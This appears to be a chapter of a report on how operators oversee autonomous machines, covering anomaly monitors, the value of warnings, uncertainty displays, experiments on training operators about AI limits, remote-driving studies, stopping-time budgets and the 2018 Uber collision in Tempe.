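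Over all distances the monitor added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were pictures of men. The only man in this test set was a construction worker, whereas the training pictures showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The monitor seems to have detected the worker's unfamiliar appearance, which is what a monitor for capes should do in the yard. There the signal should stop the tractor, but in SMIRK it keeps the car from braking for him.

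An operator therefore needs to know what the machine does when its monitor detects unfamiliar input. That response can change during development. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an earlier plan for SMIRK to prompt the driver to take over if an image looked highly anomalous. The 2022 version runs in the background without a driver interface, so the driver would not learn that it had rejected a detection.

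The monitor's silence is also easy to misread. It examines only objects that the detector has already classed as pedestrians, so it never checks a pedestrian the detector has missed. It is switched off for objects closer than 10 metres, where Borg and colleagues found its results highly unreliable. They first gave it whole pictures, which worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but one strange object made too little difference to the total, so it now examines only the area around the detected object. A driver who knew only that the car had an "anomaly monitor" might take its silence as reassurance in all these situations.

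### What a warning is worth

Bloomfield and colleagues warn that monitors can cause unsafe behaviour by being too sensitive or not sensitive enough. Suppose the yard company buys a monitor that catches 90 per cent of broken assumptions and gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of checks where nothing is wrong. The value of a warning depends on these rates and on how often assumptions fail.

Suppose an assumption is broken in 0.1 per cent of checks on ordinary days. One morning, the operator reads in the repair schedule that mechanics will be working in a lane. The operator knows that crouching people break an assumption, and estimates a 5 per cent chance that it will be broken in any given check. The table shows the expected results of 100,000 checks under each set of conditions.

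| | Ordinary day | Repair day |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a broken assumption | 0.1% | 5% |
| Checks with a broken assumption | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct warnings | 90 | 4,500 |
| False warnings | 1,998 | 1,900 |
| **Share of warnings that are right** | **4%** | **70%** |

The monitor is the same in both columns. A warning is 45 times as likely when an assumption is broken as when nothing is wrong (90 per cent divided by 2 per cent), so a warning multiplies the odds of a broken assumption by 45. This raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:22 on an ordinary day, and from 1:19 to more than 2:1 on the repair day. The repair schedule would not have helped an operator who didn't know that crouching mattered.

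If the monitor checks each of the six tractors every ten minutes, it makes 288 checks in an eight-hour shift. On ordinary days it will give about six false warnings a shift, and a correct one about every four shifts. An operator who knows nothing about the assumptions cannot tell which warning is correct, and may reasonably start to ignore them all.

The absence of an alarm is also less reassuring on some days than on others. If the monitor raises no alarm on the repair day, the chance of a broken assumption falls from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, which is still five times the chance on an ordinary day before any check.

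These results depend on the operator's estimate, which is a guess. If the true chance of a broken assumption on the repair day is 2 per cent, a warning is right only about half the time. The monitor may also catch some broken assumptions much less often than others. If it catches only 30 per cent of those that involve crouching people, a warning on the repair day is right 44 per cent of the time, and the absence of a warning is much weaker evidence that the assumption holds. Repeated warnings about the same scene add little evidence, because if the first is a false alarm, whatever caused it will probably cause the next.

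### Telling a fault from normal behaviour

Psychologists who study detection distinguish a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to report one of them. Knowing the assumptions can improve an operator's ability to tell whether one has failed, but it can also change how readily they report a failure, which is not always an improvement.

Suppose an operator watches 100 video clips, 50 of which show a broken assumption. Before reading the brief, the operator spots 20 of those 50 and wrongly reports five of the normal clips. After reading it, the operator spots 35. If false reports stay at five, the operator has become better at telling the clips apart. If they rise to 15, the operator is about as good at this as before, but more willing to report a broken assumption.

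Operators are better at this when they know where to look and what is normal. An operator who knows about capes will look at clothing, and one who knows that the detector only has to find people within 25 metres won't report a tractor for failing to react to somebody 60 metres away. Briefing operators only to "be alert for anything unusual" will probably produce more reports of every kind, including false ones.

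An operator's readiness to stop a tractor depends on what the operator expects and on how serious a mistake would be. The repair schedule changes what the operator expects, and so does knowing that no monitor covers clothing, because an operator who thinks one does may wait for its warning. If the company would accept 50 needless stops to avoid overlooking one broken assumption, the operator should stop a tractor whenever the chance of a broken assumption is above about 2 per cent. By that rule, even a warning on an ordinary day justifies a stop, although such warnings are wrong 96 per cent of the time. Operators are unlikely to work this out during a shift, so the company should tell them how readily to stop.

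### Failures with nothing to see

All of this assumes that the operator can see some sign of the failure, but there may be none. In a review of 44 studies, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) note that a model's performance can decline when its data changes while processor and memory use stay normal. An engineer watching only those measures would think the model was working properly. Users have a similar problem. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

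Knowing the assumptions helps an operator recognise a silent failure if they can see the condition that causes it or check the output independently.

| | Operator can check the output | Operator cannot check the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Condition is visible** | A person in a cape walks in front of a tractor. | A hospital short of beds admits only its sickest patients, and a model predicts which of them will die. |
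| **Condition is hidden** | The people who labelled the training pictures skipped anyone of whom only the legs showed. | A vibration sensor slowly drifts, and a model uses it to predict when a pump will fail. |

The hospital clinician knows that admissions have changed and can give the model less weight, even without being able to tell today whether a prediction is right. The yard's operator can't see a labelling mistake made two years ago, but might see its effect when a tractor fails to respond to a pair of legs.

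The pump's operator has neither advantage. Knowing that the model relies on an accurate sensor doesn't help the operator work out which predictions to doubt. The engineers have to deal with this case themselves, for example by fitting a second sensor or calibrating the first more often. Adelard expect such failures to be especially hard to detect when AI does something that neither people nor conventional software can do, because there is no other source of the right answer for comparison.

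Designers can make some failures easier to notice. The yard's screens could show an outline around every person the detector has found. If somebody within 25 metres of a tractor had no outline, the operator could spot the miss before the tractor failed to brake. The operator would still have to be looking at the right screen, and might get into the habit of looking for outlines instead of people.

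### Explanations that suit the moment

Ward and Habli's *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2020) offers a way to judge displays like these. The pattern is a reusable argument that people can understand a model well enough for a given purpose. It has three branches: the method has to explain the right thing faithfully, the explanation has to suit its context (time, setting and audience), and its format has to make sense to the people who use it.

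The outlines do fairly well on this test. They are faithful, because they show the detector's actual output instead of an approximate account of how it works. They appear on the screen the operator is already watching, while there is still time to act, and they need no technical knowledge. A coloured map of the pixels that most influenced the detector would fail the test, because it would not help an operator who has only three seconds. It might help the duty engineer an hour later. Ward and Habli make a similar distinction between a diagnostic tool, for which a clinician may need an explanation of every result, and a driverless vehicle, for which an explanation may be needed only after an incident.

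The worked example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing retinal disease. One neural network turns a scan of the eye into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians also work from tissues to diagnosis, so they can follow the system's logic even though neither network is explainable on its own. They can also check the map against the scan. If the map shows fluid where the scan shows none, they have a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

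An explanation can also make a fault harder to detect. Ward and Habli cite research showing that explanations can mislead users even when they closely match a model's outputs. Such explanations may not capture causes, quite different explanations may fit equally well, and a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation. An operator who gets a convincing reason for a wrong output may stop looking for the fault.

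### Showing uncertainty to operators

Recent designs give operators a forecast and a measure of its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents such a system for control rooms that oversee ship refuelling. Hydrogen is colourless and odourless, and ordinary sensors show only its present concentration. The system estimates the size of a leak and forecasts how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds. A separate conventional system shuts everything down if the gas reaches a flammable concentration, so an operator who misreads the bounds loses early warning but still has the shutdown system. The published results cover the accuracy of the forecasts and their bounds on experimental data, but do not show whether operators act sooner or better.

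Studies with users give mixed results. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes two earlier studies of automated cars. In one, a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty increased people's trust and awareness of the situation. In the other, with abstract bars, people trusted the car less but took control sooner. For a safety driver, the second result may well be better.

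The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* lists signals of certainty among the factors that help clinicians match their trust to an AI's competence. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found only two studies that tested such signals directly. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain. That is a serious drawback for catching silent failures, because the AI may appear highly certain even when it is wrong. In the other study, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts.

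More detailed displays of uncertainty are not necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested ways of showing uncertainty in language models' answers. Marking it word by word made people agree with the AI more often, and marking it for each stated relationship discouraged them from checking elsewhere. A language model's own statements of confidence are a particularly poor guide. According to *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), they are strongly overconfident, and experiments link them to excessive reliance.

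*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports interviews, questionnaires and eye tracking with 16 healthcare professionals in a hospital. Whether explanations helped depended on where and when they appeared, how noticeable they were and how much detail they gave. This fits Ward and Habli's point about context, although someone planning a rota has far more time to read than someone watching a tractor.

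For the yard, "Tractor 3: picture blurred, check lens" would probably be more useful than "Tractor 3: confidence 0.62". The operator can check the message against the picture, and the brief already includes instructions for dealing with a blurred camera.

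## Training operators on a system's limits, and what experiments show

A message such as "picture blurred, check lens" helps only an operator who has learned why a blurred picture matters and what to do about it. If the yard company sets aside two days to train a new operator, the trainer has to decide how frank to be about the tractors' weaknesses, how much to explain, and how much time to spend on practice.

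Researchers have run experiments relevant to these choices, but rarely with people who do safety work. Most participants were members of the public paid a few dollars to label pictures or price flats online. Three papers from 2025 include remote drivers, who steer cars through Las Vegas from a control room and whose work is the closest to that of the yard's operator. The experiments described here tested knowledge such as where a system fails or how it works. None asked people to learn any part of an assurance case, so a trainer has to judge how far the results apply to one.

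### What to say first

A trainer could present the tractors' good record first and their weaknesses later. New operators would then start with confidence, and might less often stop a tractor without reason.

Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, compared frank and reassuring introductions to adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The system is much simpler than the yard's detector, but it also needs a person to supervise it and take over when it fails. The researchers chose 51 drivers from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups. One group read about every failure that might occur, one read a description that mentioned no failures, and one read about extra failures that never happened. All the drivers then drove the same 56 kilometres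 of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks.

Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that drivers with wrong or incomplete ideas about the system gradually corrected them through experience, but the more they had to correct, the less they trusted and accepted the system. Drivers who were not told about the system's failures trusted it more only at the start, and their trust then fell steadily as they ran into its limitations. The dissertation concludes that trial and error is not enough without accompanying information.

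A driver in a simulator can discover a failure without hurting anybody. An operator in the yard who learns from experience that the detector misses people behind wheels may learn it by seeing an accident, so the case for telling people openly about a system's limits is stronger in the yard than in the experiment. The result for wrong descriptions is also a reason to leave failures that engineers have only imagined out of the operator brief.

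*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) examined how drivers reacted when the cruise control failed. Their reactions depended on their mental model, meaning their idea of what the system does and when it stops working. The study found no effect of trust in the system, though with only 26 participants it could easily have missed a modest one. Still, it suggests that a trainer should care more about whether operators understand the tractors correctly than about whether they feel confident.

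### Describing where the system fails

Most of the yard's operator brief describes conditions in which the detector may fail. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether such descriptions help people correct an AI's mistakes. They recruited 225 people online for three labelling tasks. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw the answer plus a short note whenever the case was of a type the AI handled poorly. A typical note gave the AI's accuracy for that type of case as 20 per cent.

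Each person labelled 30 cases. The researchers made up the AI's answers to control its mistakes. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, two of five cases from one group it was weak on, and one of five from another.

| Task | Weak groups that had notes | Effect of the notes in those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real hotel reviews from fake ones | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | No clear effect in either |
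| Naming what a satellite picture shows | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No clear effect in either |
| Naming birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | No clear effect for wrens, more correct answers for woodpeckers |

In the woodpecker experiment, people who saw the AI's answer without a note did worse than people who had no AI. They could tell the birds apart, but they accepted the AI's answer instead of looking for themselves. Adding the note corrected this. Similarly, an operator in the yard can easily see a person in front of a tractor, and the danger is that the operator will rely on the detector instead of looking.

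The hotel review experiment shows how a true and relevant note can fail to help. People working alone got about 56 per cent right, little better than guessing, so their own judgement was little help when a note warned them that the AI was probably wrong. But because a review could only be real or fake, anyone who read that the AI was right 20 per cent of the time could have given the opposite answer and been right 80 per cent of the time. The participants did not do this often enough to improve their results. Cabrera and colleagues think the notes were not "actionable" enough, and a note that said "choose the opposite answer" might have worked much better. This supports having the column in the yard's brief that tells people what to do.

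The paper's summary, that such descriptions can significantly improve accuracy, needs qualifying. In two of the tasks, people with the AI and the notes did clearly better overall than people working alone, but not clearly better than people who had the AI without notes. The researchers also think the notes encouraged people to rely more on the AI in cases that had no note. That helped in the experiment because the AI was nearly always right in those cases. In the yard, an operator who has learned four dangers might be less alert to others, such as a man carrying a sheet of plywood.

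People needed practice even with a note in front of them. On the hotel reviews, those with notes started out no better than those without, but their accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points over the 30 cases. On the birds, it rose by about nine points. People with notes rated the AI's helpfulness and their trust in it no differently from people without notes, so asking operators how much they trust the tractors would not show whether they had learned the brief.

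The AI in this experiment was wrong on eight of 30 cases, so participants had frequent reason to stay alert, whereas the yard's detector misses about one person in an ordinary week. Participants also saw the notes beside the case while deciding, but an operator has to remember the brief.

### Leaving people to find the failures

A trainer might prefer to let operators learn where the tractors fail by watching them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn this way. Online workers played a game in which an imaginary AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The objects differed in shape, size and colour, but nobody could tell by eye which were defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's judgement gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a button to get the correct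 answer, which earned nothing. Workers could therefore make money only by learning when Marvin made mistakes. Accepting a judgement paid, on average, only if it was more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first decided that small red circles were the problem, then lost money on small blue ones. After about 45 rounds she had worked out that colour did not matter, and she made far fewer mistakes. Workers earned less when Marvin was wrong about two separate kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, and when the objects had more features.

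Irregular mistakes were harder to learn. Workers still improved with practice when Marvin was wrong about only 70 or 85 per cent of the objects covered by the rule. But when it was wrong about 85 per cent of those objects and 15 per cent of all others, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half.

The payments may explain part of this last result. If Marvin is wrong 15 per cent of the time on objects outside the rule, accepting its judgement on them earns an average of only 1 cent, so a worker who pressed the button every time gave up very little. Each version also had only 25 workers. Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, so the results probably overstate how well the average person would do. The game's age matters less, because Marvin was never a real AI and the experiment is about how people learn.

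The yard's detector would be harder to learn about than Marvin in any of these versions. If two people a day are crouching or half-hidden, the operator will see the detector find nearly all of them and miss about one every ten days. From experience alone, the operator would most naturally learn that the detector is good at finding people who crouch.

Engineers can make the trainer's job easier by choosing a detector whose failures are easy to describe. If two detectors miss the same number of people, but one misses mainly people who are crouching and the other misses people of every kind, only the first gives operators something to watch for. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider this when choosing between models, and suggest that slightly lower accuracy can be acceptable if the failures are easier to describe. In the yard, this would make sense only if operators could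 catch the extra misses, which is doubtful when they have three seconds. The evidence is still thin. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors* noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

### Showing how the system works

An operator who understood how the detector works might be able to predict its failures without a list of them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a version of this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four online experiments with 3,800 people. The participants estimated the prices of flats with help from a simple model. They all saw the same flats and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. In the simplest version of the formula, each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot added $1,000.

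The formula took no account of how many bathrooms a flat needs, so the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Those who saw the simplest formula were the best at predicting the model's answers, but their better understanding of the model did not help them notice its mistake.

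The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message helped people correct the price, whether or not they saw the formula. Without it, those who saw the formula again did worse than those who did not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers distracted people from the flat itself.

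The model also did some harm when people could not see how it worked. With its help, they priced one test flat, a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, less accurately than people who had no model, although it helped on ordinary flats. The same pattern appeared with the woodpeckers, where a wrong answer on the screen led people away from a judgement they could have made themselves.

Pricing a flat is slow, harmless work, and a formula with two parts is very different from a neural network. But the yard's operator also has limited attention, and a screen full of scores and coloured maps would draw some of it away from the picture of the lane. The experiments are a reason to spend little of the two days on how neural networks work. They also suggest an exercise in which the trainer freezes a recording before the detector's output appears, asks the trainee whether the tractor should brake, and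 only then shows whether the detector found anyone.

Only the researchers themselves benefited from knowing the formula. They chose a flat with too many bathrooms because they could see that the formula would overprice it. Engineers who draft an operator brief can likewise use their knowledge of a model to work out which situations to warn operators about.

### Teaching people about unfamiliar data

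Operators read in the brief that the detector may miss people who look different from those in the yard's recordings. They are supposed to apply this lesson about unfamiliar data to cases that the brief does not mention.

Many experiments cannot show whether teaching operators about a system's limits works, because they test people on data similar to the AI's training data. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that this usual set-up limits what people and AI can achieve together. An AI performs worse on data unlike its training data, which is where a person can add the most.

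Accuracy figures do not help much with this because they may not hold for unfamiliar data, as *To Err Is AI!* (2024) points out. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that people who understood a system's accuracy better did not necessarily rely on it more appropriately. The pathologists in Google's study also did not know what to do with such figures, so the trainer can probably leave "one miss in 5,000" out of the course.

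A warning about the particular case seems to work better. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, measured how unfamiliar each input was and displayed the result as a confidence score. In their user study, participants making medical decisions trusted results with high scores and disregarded those with low ones. This shows that people will act on such a score, but whether they should depends on how well it identifies the cases the model gets wrong.

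The confidence score and the red message about bathrooms both marked an unusual case as it appeared. The radio call from the gate serves the same purpose in the yard, so a trainer should rehearse it with the gate staff and the operator together.

Neither experiment tested whether people who have learned the general principle can recognise an unusual case unaided. The yard company could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. It would give one group of trainees the instructions about capes, crouching and dirty lenses, and a second group the same instructions plus the sentence about the recordings. Both groups would then watch video that included somebody carrying plywood. If the second group stopped the tractor more often for the person carrying plywood, but not for ordinary pedestrians, then knowing one assumption of the safety case would have helped.

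### Knowing what to do and doing it in time

The remote drivers in Las Vegas work for Vay Technology, which runs a car-sharing service with remotely driven cars. They drive from a desk with three screens, a steering wheel and pedals. During training, a safety driver sits in the car and takes over when necessary. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied 25 trainees over about 14,300 kilometres on public roads. The safety driver took over 183 times because of something the remote driver had done or failed to do, or about once every 78 kilometres.

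In 35 of these cases, the remote driver braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light. Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of experience accounted for 27 of the 35. In 25 of those 27 cases, the driver recognised the sign or light and said so aloud, but still did not brake adequately. In the other two, the driver was paying attention to other road users and did not react to the sign.

These drivers had seen the sign and knew what it meant, so more instruction about stop signs would have helped little. They lacked a feel for braking a distant car through a screen, without the sensation of slowing down. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) reports a survey of 19 of the company's drivers, 11 of whom described braking as a challenge. Experienced drivers had worked out tricks, such as lifting off the accelerator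 a few metres before braking seemed necessary, or lining up a marker on the screen with the stop line.

The number of takeovers fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. There was no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the training programme rather than from driving itself. Hans works for Vay, which has an interest in the results, although the finding that beginners often brake too late is unfavourable to the company.

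The yard's operator only has to press a button, which takes less skill than braking smoothly, but must do it within about three seconds. An operator who can recite the brief perfectly may still take five. Only practice can show this, and normal work provides very little, because even at the limit that claim 1 allows, a miss happens only about once every five days. Thirty staged misses in an afternoon would give a trainee as much practice as five months in the control room. But trainees know that staged misses are coming, so they will probably react faster than they would during normal work.

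### Practising in the actual operating domain

The yard company could buy a general course in supervising driverless vehicles, or train its operators on the lanes and cameras they will watch. BSI Flex 1887, a British guide to remote driving, stresses realistic training environments and familiarity with the conditions of use. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) compared Vay drivers who had trained for a particular part of Las Vegas with drivers who had only the general training. Drivers with local training made far fewer sharp left turns, but the two groups did not differ clearly in how hard they braked.

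| | General training only | Local training as well |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 13 |
| Distance driven | About 1,670 km | About 1,833 km |
| Length of street in the area | 1,767 km | 9 km |
| Distance driven for each sharp left turn | 19 km | 110 km |

The third row seriously weakens the comparison. The drivers with local training covered a 9-kilometre network about 200 times, while the others drove each street in a much larger area less than once on average. Repetition alone would make anyone corner more smoothly. Hans and colleagues acknowledge that differences in traffic and road design between the areas may have influenced the results, and they do not report assigning drivers to the groups at random.

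They also compared two kinds of local training. One covered the area road by road, including rare and worst-case situations, and the other used a set of representative scenarios. Drivers with the road-by-road training braked hard less often, and with less force when they did. These drivers were also much more experienced. Drivers with more than 500 kilometres of remote driving experience covered about 77 per cent of the distance in that group, against 9 per cent in the scenario group. Since takeovers fall sharply over the first few hundred kilometres, experience alone could account for much of the difference.

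Sharp braking is also an imperfect measure of safety, because the data would count braking hard for a child as a harsh event even though it is the right response. None of these comparisons measured whether drivers noticed a fault in the system, and driving a car is a different job from watching six self-driving tractors.

Hans and colleagues recommend scenarios for most of the area and detailed training for high-risk parts such as the Las Vegas Strip. Their reasons are sensible, though the evidence is weak. In the yard, an operator could practise on a handful of typical scenes and then study the gate crossing and the repair lane in detail, since most people on foot will be there. The operator could also learn things from the yard's own camera footage that no general course can teach, such as how poorly clothing shows up on the gate camera in the rain.

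### A course for the yard

The table sets out what the experiments found about catching or correcting failures.

| What people learned or practised | Did they handle failures better? | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| An honest description of the failures before use | Not known. Trust fell over time when the description left failures out. | Beggiato and Krems |
| A note about a weakness, shown beside the case | In one group of cases out of six | Cabrera and colleagues |
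| The pattern of failures, learned from feedback | Yes for simple, consistent patterns, but hardly at all for scattered mistakes | Bansal and colleagues |
| How the model works | No, and in three of four experiments they did worse | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |
| A message that this case is unusual | Yes | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |
| Practice at the controls | Takeovers fell with experience, without a comparison group | Hans and Adamy |
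| Training in the actual operating domain | Not known. Some driving became smoother. | Hans and colleagues |

The experimental evidence is strongest for pointing out an unusual case when it appears and weakest for explaining how the system works, at least for people who have to spot mistakes while they work. Describing the system's failures helps when people can judge better than the machine and know what to do with the warning. An operator looking at a person in a lane can make that better judgement, and a well-written brief can explain how to act on the warning.

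On the first morning, the trainer could therefore walk the new operator through the yard and explain that the detector misses people, which people it misses most, and what the company relies on the operator to do. The operator would spend the rest of the day on recordings from the yard's cameras, judging each scene before seeing the detector's output. Many scenes should show nothing wrong, because an operator who has practised only on failures may learn to stop every tractor. Several should show the detector finding a crouching person, so that the operator learns not to take one success as proof that crouching is safe.

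The second day would cover the stop button, the radio call from the gate and the conversation with the duty engineer. Part of it should take place late in a shift, with trainees watching six screens while a telephone rings. If trainees who expect a miss still need more than three seconds, more training is unlikely to make claim 3 hold, and the company should slow the tractors down.

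## Responding, reporting and keeping operators' knowledge current

An operator who recognises a broken assumption has to act on it, often within seconds. Stage 7 of SACE, the University of York's guidance on complete autonomous systems, covers this moment. In version 1.1 (July 2026), Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to show that a machine recognises the edge of its operating domain, stays safe while crossing it, and follows a "minimum risk strategy" once outside it.

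No machine can recognise the edge of its domain perfectly, so engineers approximate it and leave a margin. If a drone can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h, for instance, they may set its limit at 12 km/h. The machine can still recognise the edge too late, get it wrong, or switch back and forth between inside and outside. If fog in the yard keeps visibility close to the limit, the tractors might stop and start every few minutes. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the machine as outside its domain for a minimum period each time it leaves. An operator who doesn't know about that period may think a tractor standing still in clear air is faulty.

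No instrument in the yard detects capes, so the operator has to recognise them. Engineers should ask how late the operator is likely to notice a cape, how often they will be wrong, and how soon they will decide that the danger is over. The last question is easy to forget. Contractors may take their capes off in the canteen and put them on again when it next rains, so the operator could decide too soon.

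Hawkins and colleagues describe the crossing with four states, which in the yard might be:

| | Inside the operating domain | Outside the operating domain |
|---|---|---|
| **Tractor drives itself** | State 1: normal work | State 2: a tractor drives among people in capes |
| **Tractor does not drive itself** | State 3: the operator has stopped a tractor needlessly | State 4: the operator has stopped a tractor because of the capes |

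The operator brief tells the operator to move the tractor from state 2 to state 4. According to the guidance, a move from state 4 back to state 2 should never happen, and would mean an error in the machine's detection or processing. In the yard, a person could also cause this move by restarting a tractor while the capes are still around. The rule that only an engineer can clear a restart is therefore as important as the stop button.

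Stopping is the yard's minimum-risk strategy, and it suits most of the dangers in the brief. Elsewhere, the manoeuvre that was meant to reduce the risk has itself done harm. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, recounts how a robotaxi run by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, misdiagnosed the crash and pulled over with the person trapped underneath. It had sent an alert to its remote operations centre but did not wait for an answer. (Philip Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years.)

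A vehicle that stops immediately can also block others' way. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses incidents in which first responders had to contact remote assistance or manually disable a failing vehicle's self-driving. The US road safety regulator warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026). A tractor could similarly stop across the yard's ambulance route, so the company has to decide beforehand who may move it and how.

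A machine can also hand control to a person. Hawkins and colleagues are cautious about this, and cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer an automated car steadily after taking over. Handovers are rare, so operators get little practice at them, and they tend to happen in difficult situations. An operator who misunderstands what the machine is doing may also override it when it is behaving safely. The yard's operator doesn't have to steer, which removes the longest delay, but still has to see the problem and decide what to do.

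### A time budget for the operator

Suppose the yard company buys new tractors with better brakes and wants to run them at 6 metres per second, about 22 km/h. The video reaches the control room 0.3 seconds late, and the operator needs 3 seconds to perceive the danger and decide. The tractor then brakes at 3 m/s², losing 3 metres per second of speed every second. The distance it needs is:

**stopping distance = speed × (video delay + operator's time) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)**

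At 6 m/s, the tractor travels 19.8 metres before the brakes come on and another 6 metres while braking, or about 26 metres in all. If somebody steps out from behind a container 20 metres ahead, the brakes come on when the tractor is 20 centimetres away, and it hits the person at almost full speed even though the operator has done everything right.

| Arrangement | Distance needed | Does it stop within 20 m? |
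|---|---|---|
| As planned, at 6 m/s | 25.8 m | No |
| No video delay | 24.0 m | No |
| Brakes twice as strong | 22.8 m | No |
| Speed reduced to 4.8 m/s | 19.7 m | Yes, just |
| Speed reduced to 4.8 m/s, but the operator needs 5 seconds | 29.3 m | No |

Better equipment cannot make the plan work, because the tractor covers most of the distance before the operator acts. The operator is a safeguard only if the tractor travels at about 17 km/h (4.8 m/s) or slower. For an operator who needs five seconds, the limit is about 12 km/h.

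The existing tractors have a similar problem. At 15 km/h they travel nearly 14 metres in 3.3 seconds and need up to 12 more metres to stop. The total is just over the 25 metres at which the detector is supposed to find people, so a video delay that claim 3 omits is enough to defeat the claim.

A delay of 0.3 seconds is realistic. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, based on figures that driverless-vehicle companies supplied in 2026. One company put its worst case at 500 milliseconds. The stop command also takes time to travel back to the vehicle. A time budget should use the worst delay the company is willing to operate with, since actual delays will exceed the average about half the time.

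If the connection fails completely, the operator cannot stop the vehicle. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) lists safeguards that engineers can build into the vehicle, including a safe stop when the connection drops and a speed limit that depends on how close other objects are. With such a limit, the yard's tractors could slow down beside the container stacks, where people come into view late, and go faster in the open.

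### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The operator, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to take over if needed, and probably had enough time to prevent the death but didn't. The fullest account, the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

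| Seconds before impact | What the system registered | What the car did | Where the operator was looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at about 71 km/h | Down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | No change | Down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, standing still or moving along the next lane | No change | Down |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still | No change | Down |
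| 2.5 | A bicycle, moving along the next lane | No change | Down |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around it | Down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Began a one-second pause without emergency braking | Down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | At the road |
| 0.02 | – | Hit her at about 63 km/h | At the road, starting to steer |

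The sensors detected the woman early. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not tell that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber had built in the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to see the danger and take over, but the car gave no warning when the pause began. If, after the pause, the system's permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the system did not brake hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

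Volvo's own automatic braking might have helped, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. The automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond.

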